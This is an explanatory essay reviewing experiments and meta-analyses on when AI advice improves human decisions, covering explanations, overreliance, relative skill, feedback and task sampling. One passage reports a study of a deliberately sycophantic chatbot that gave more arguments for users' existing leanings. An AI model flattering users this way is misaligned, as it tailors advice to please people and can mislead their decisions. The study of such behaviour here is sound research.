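*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) noted that several earlier studies had found that explanations improved decisions, on tasks as different as spotting fake reviews and predicting loan defaults. In all of those studies, though, the AI alone did better than people with its help, so an explanation could raise accuracy just by persuading people to agree with the AI more often. Bansal and colleagues therefore selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Crowd workers judged whether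 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation.

On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, for example, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks.

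When the AI was wrong on beer reviews or law-school questions, people who saw an explanation of its answer did worse than people who saw only its confidence, but when it was wrong on book reviews, they did about 5% better. Most of the book reviews the AI got wrong were ones that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants noticed these mistakes and started ignoring the AI. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants in the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for the law-school questions. The AI was wrong on only eight reviews in each set, so the difference may be partly due to chance. But beer and book reviews are very similar tasks, and the result on one didn't clearly hold on the other.

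*To rely or not to rely?* gave the same people two tasks, so differences between participants can't explain any difference in results between the tasks. Participants answered two law-school questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. The researchers added a reminder to verify the language model's advice, highlighted words for which the model's uncertainty was high, or left out the final answer so that participants had to work it out from the reasoning.

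Leaving out the answer helped people resist harmful advice on both tasks. The share they resisted rose from 44% to 63% on the law-school questions and from 15% to 43% on the jars, where any move towards the advice counted as following it. But on the jars, people also followed much less of the helpful advice (67%, down from 91%). The drop on the law-school questions was small enough to be due to chance.

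The reminder had a statistically significant effect on the law-school questions but not on the jars. The researchers divided the rate at which people followed helpful advice by the rate at which they followed harmful advice, so a higher ratio is better. With the reminder, the ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 on the law-school questions and from 1.07 to 1.17 on the jars. These results don't establish that reminders help with reasoning but not with estimation, because an effect can be significant on one task and not on another even when the two effects don't reliably differ. To show that the task matters, researchers have to test the difference between the effects.

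Cohen and colleagues found a much larger difference between tasks. On Raven puzzles, no form of extra support was significantly better than showing the AI's answer alone. On law-school questions, people who also read a language model's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answer. With these explanations, people corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors on the puzzles and 47.5% on the law-school questions.

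Written explanations may work better for verbal arguments than for grids of shapes, because readers can check them against the passage. But the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the puzzles and from ChatGPT-5 on the law-school questions, so ChatGPT-5's explanations may just have been better. Each format also had only 20 participants per task. Even on the law-school questions, a finding about one kind of explanation didn't hold for another. Cohen and colleagues reused Bansal and colleagues' expert-written explanations for those questions, and people who read them got only 55.5% right.

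*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) used two tasks with different participants. University graduates answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed fictional patients from lists of symptoms. Everyone completed 30 cases with a simulated AI, learned the right answer after each one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. On both tasks, people accepted more wrong advice when their trust was high and rejected more right advice when it was low.

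Srinivasan and Thomason then adapted the advice to these ratings. The AI gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. On both tasks, the supporting reasons reduced underreliance and the opposing reasons reduced overreliance. Giving supporting reasons in every case was less useful and lowered the doctors' accuracy. A ten-second pause before the final decision when trust was high also reduced overreliance, but it was tested only on the science questions.

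In these four studies, more than the subject of the task changed.

| Tasks compared | What else changed |
|---|---|
| Reviews and law-school questions | AI's accuracy (84% and 65%), number of cases (50 and 20), pay per right answer (5 and 30 cents), kind of explanation |
| Law-school questions and jars | Form of the answer, length of the advice, what counted as following it |
| Raven puzzles and law-school questions | AI model, participants |
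| Science questions and diagnosis | Participants, number of options (2 and 4), base pay ($1 and $2) |

These extra changes make it harder to explain why results differ, because any of them could be the cause, but they make agreement more informative. If advice adapted to users' trust helps both graduates answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, the benefit can't depend on being a layperson or on having only two options. It could still depend on something the two tasks shared, such as participants learning the right answer immediately, which doctors seldom do at work.

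### Who is better at the task

Meta-analyses cover far more tasks than any single experiment. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* drew 370 effects from experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. The table instead compares people with AI to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, so a positive number means synergy.

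| Effects included | Average, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, participants choose from a fixed set of options, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effects came from creation tasks, and their average gain was not significantly different from zero, but it was significantly different from the average for decision tasks. The researchers suggest that creation tasks divide more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each make the whole decision, and then the person chooses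 between the two answers.

Whether people or the AI did better alone made a larger difference than the type of task. The meta-analysis describes an experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for several tasks, including these two.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |

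People may have done worse than the AI on hotel reviews because the two made the same mistakes, leaving nothing to gain from combining their answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, the chance that at least one of them was right would be $1 - 0.45 \times 0.27$, or about 88%, on hotel reviews and 95% on birds. There would then have been plenty to gain on both tasks, but people realized most of it only on birds. The researchers' explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. On hotel reviews, people were close to guessing, so they had little basis for choosing between their own answer and the AI's.

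Relative skill also changes how to read the overall average of −0.23. Treat the 370 effects, very roughly, as a mixture in which a share $x$ comes from tasks where people are better:

$$0.46\,x - 0.54\,(1-x) = x - 0.54$$

The average effect equals −0.23 when $x$, the share of effects from tasks where people are better than the AI, is about 0.31. If that share had been above 54%, the average would have been positive, even with no change in how people used advice. This calculation ignores how the meta-analysis weights its effects, but it shows how strongly the average depends on which tasks researchers picked. According to the meta-analysis, the topics researchers choose may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory.

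The difference in results between decision and creation tasks may also come from the relative skill of people and AI. In the newer meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, the AI alone clearly outperformed people alone on decision tasks, while the two were closer on creation tasks. If that was also true of the earlier studies, some of the apparent effect of task type was an effect of relative skill.

### Feedback and explanations

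Another possible reason for the lack of synergy is that participants seldom get a chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. They found that a typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice, and that only ten of the 74 gave participants feedback on the right answers.

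In studies with explanations, the average effect was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues argue that people need feedback to learn when an explanation indicates a reliable answer. However, the positive average comes from just 24 effects, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways.

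Bansal and colleagues' experiment shows how that could happen. Participants received feedback and explanations and achieved synergy, which fits the theory. But participants achieved just as much synergy with only a confidence score, so the explanations weren't the reason. A more likely reason is that the researchers matched the AI's accuracy to people's. Green and Chen did vary feedback at random in their pretrial and loan experiments, and it made predictions worse, though partly because of how they scored overconfident answers.

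The 2026 meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with its predecessor, which covered mostly older kinds of AI. It can therefore show whether the earlier patterns hold in new studies. As the first section reported, it also found augmentation without synergy. That result has now held across two largely separate sets of tasks and two generations of technology, but the patterns behind it were less stable.

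| Feature | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than people alone | More augmentation | More augmentation |
| AI gives an explanation | No significant effect | More augmentation |
| Person and AI do different parts of the task | No significant effect | More augmentation and more synergy |
| Participants are crowd workers | No significant effect | Less augmentation |

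Explanations may matter more now because language models write better ones. The 2026 analysis also has five times as many effects, so it can detect smaller differences. The result may also come from people agreeing with the AI more often, since Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. When the AI is accurate, accepting more of its answers can be enough to produce augmentation, as with the fake hotel reviews. The 2026 result for explanations concerns augmentation only, as we would expect if explanations mainly increase agreement.

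AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Random errors in coding whether a study used explanations would tend to hide a real effect rather than create a false one, but systematic errors could do either.

### Why the task is hard to isolate

Suppose one study finds that explanations help radiologists read scans, and another finds that they don't help crowd workers judge film reviews. The radiologists received a flat fee and used an AI that was right 95% of the time. The crowd workers earned a bonus for each right answer and used an AI that was right 80% of the time. The studies differ in task, participants, pay and AI accuracy, so we can't tell from comparing them which of the four made explanations useful. Testing every combination of two tasks, two groups, two pay schemes and two levels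 of accuracy would take $2^4 = 16$ versions of the experiment. Some of these would make little sense, because crowd workers asked to read scans would mostly be guessing.

More studies help only if these features vary independently across them. If medical studies nearly always use experts and accurate AI systems, while leisure studies use crowd workers and less accurate ones, a meta-analysis can show that results differ between medicine and leisure, but not why. Both meta-analyses tested most features one at a time, so *AutoAnalysis* presents the patterns it found as hypotheses for future experiments.

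Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, argue that this problem affects most of the behavioural sciences. Researchers design an experiment to test a theory, and use habit or convenience to decide any details the theory doesn't specify. Two teams studying the same effect will choose different details, and often leave them out of their papers. If their results conflict, nobody can tell whether one team is wrong or both are right about different situations. Larger samples and exact replications make each result more reliable, but don't show how the results fit together.

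### Sampling tasks

Behavioural researchers sample people carefully but usually pick a single task by hand. Almaatouq and colleagues cite the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who suggested in 1947 that a good sample of situations may matter more than a good sample of people, because people probably differ less from one another than situations do.

A formula shows what a single task costs. Imagine an experiment with $N$ participants, half with AI and half without, who make one decision each. The researchers draw $k$ tasks at random from some larger set, and the true effect of the AI varies between tasks with a standard deviation of $\tau$. If they measure effects in standard deviations of individual performance, the 95% margin of error for the average effect over the whole set is about

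$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{4}{N}}$$

If $\tau = 0.2$, a study with 1,500 participants and one task has a margin of 0.40. Recruiting 15,000 participants for the same task reduces it only to 0.39, because the extra people provide no information about other tasks. Spreading the original 1,500 over 30 tasks reduces it to 0.12.

Many people fear that AI sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to flatter users and support what they already think, pushes users towards more extreme choices. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment using 30 tasks from an earlier economics paper by Enke and colleagues, including dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings and deciding how much to save. Each of the 1,510 participants did ten of the tasks, picked at random. For each one, participants said which way they were leaning, and then either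 decided at once or talked to a chatbot first.

Because Conlon and Schwardmann used somebody else's list of tasks, they couldn't pick ones likely to produce a striking result. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. The estimated effect was in that direction in 25 of the 30 tasks. Of the 249 researchers they asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chatbot to move people further apart.

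One task came close to supporting that prediction. When participants said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee, the chatbot moved the two groups apart (p = 0.054). If none of 30 tasks had a real effect, about three would still reach p < 0.1 by chance, half of them in each direction, so the coffee result may be noise. But a team that had studied only coffee could easily have published it as a warning about sycophancy.

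Each task had only about 170 decisions with the ordinary chatbot and 170 without it, so the experiment can estimate the average across tasks much better than it can show which tasks differ. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared groups of tasks, such as moral and non-moral or simple and complex, and found no significant differences.

Almaatouq and colleagues want to learn how an effect varies as well as its average. They propose first listing every feature of an experiment that might matter. In their example, which is about group performance, they would take some features from existing schemes for classifying tasks, including the one by Wood that Salimzadeh and colleagues based their complexity scores on. For AI advice, the list might include how accurate people and the AI are alone, how many options there are, how long the advice takes to check, and whether participants get feedback. Every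 possible experiment then has a position in a space with one dimension per feature. Researchers run experiments at a sample of positions, build a model that predicts the results at other positions, and test its predictions with new experiments.

Researchers have already done something similar for choices between gambles. Psychologists had long thought that people weigh losses more heavily than gains and give small probabilities too much weight. A team collected decisions on more than 10,000 pairs of gambles and found that both tendencies were real but varied in strength with the gamble. Overreliance could likewise be real but stronger on some tasks than on others.

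### Cost and the choice of set

With only two values for each feature, eight features give 256 possible experiments and 20 give more than a million. Researchers don't have to run them all, because they can use statistical methods to choose the next experiment that would teach them most. Almaatouq and colleagues also argue that one large study costs less than the many separate ones it would replace. That may be true for the field as a whole, but the team that runs the large study has to pay for it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the typical participant spent an hour on the tasks.

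For studies that sample many tasks, expert time is a harder limit than money. Crowd workers can switch from a task about coffee to one about savings within minutes, but researchers cannot assign 200 obstetricians to a random mix of tasks from medicine, law and finance. If researchers sample only tasks that lay people can learn quickly, they will estimate the average result precisely, but only for the kind of task the field already overuses.

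Any average across tasks also depends on the set the tasks come from. Enke and colleagues got most of their tasks from leading behavioural economists, so Conlon and Schwardmann's result applies to the decisions economists like to study and may not apply to someone asking a chatbot whether to leave their husband. Researchers have no census of the decisions people make with AI to sample from, and a list based on published studies would have the same gaps as those studies, such as the shortage of hiring tasks.

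Researchers can also unknowingly leave an important feature off the list. Two experiments at the same position would then give different results, which would at least show that something is missing. Musslick and colleagues, in a commentary on the proposal, worry that researchers will commit to a space too early. In many areas, researchers are still working out which experiments capture what they want to study, and a large investment in one kind could discourage them from inventing better ones. This concern seems serious for studies of AI advice, because most existing tasks have fixed options and a single recommendation, while many people now use AI through long conversations.

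A less demanding step is for researchers to agree on a common set of tasks, as *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* recommends, along with standard ways of paying participants and a shared store of data. Results would then be much easier to compare. But researchers would need to replace the tasks regularly, or they could end up using them because everyone else does, as has happened with COMPAS.

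The set would also become outdated as AI improves. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the AI got 65% of the law-school questions right, about the same as people. A newer model that got nearly all of them right would be far more accurate than people, and relative skill was one of the strongest predictors of synergy in the 2024 meta-analysis. A result from 2020 may therefore not hold with a newer model, even on the same task.
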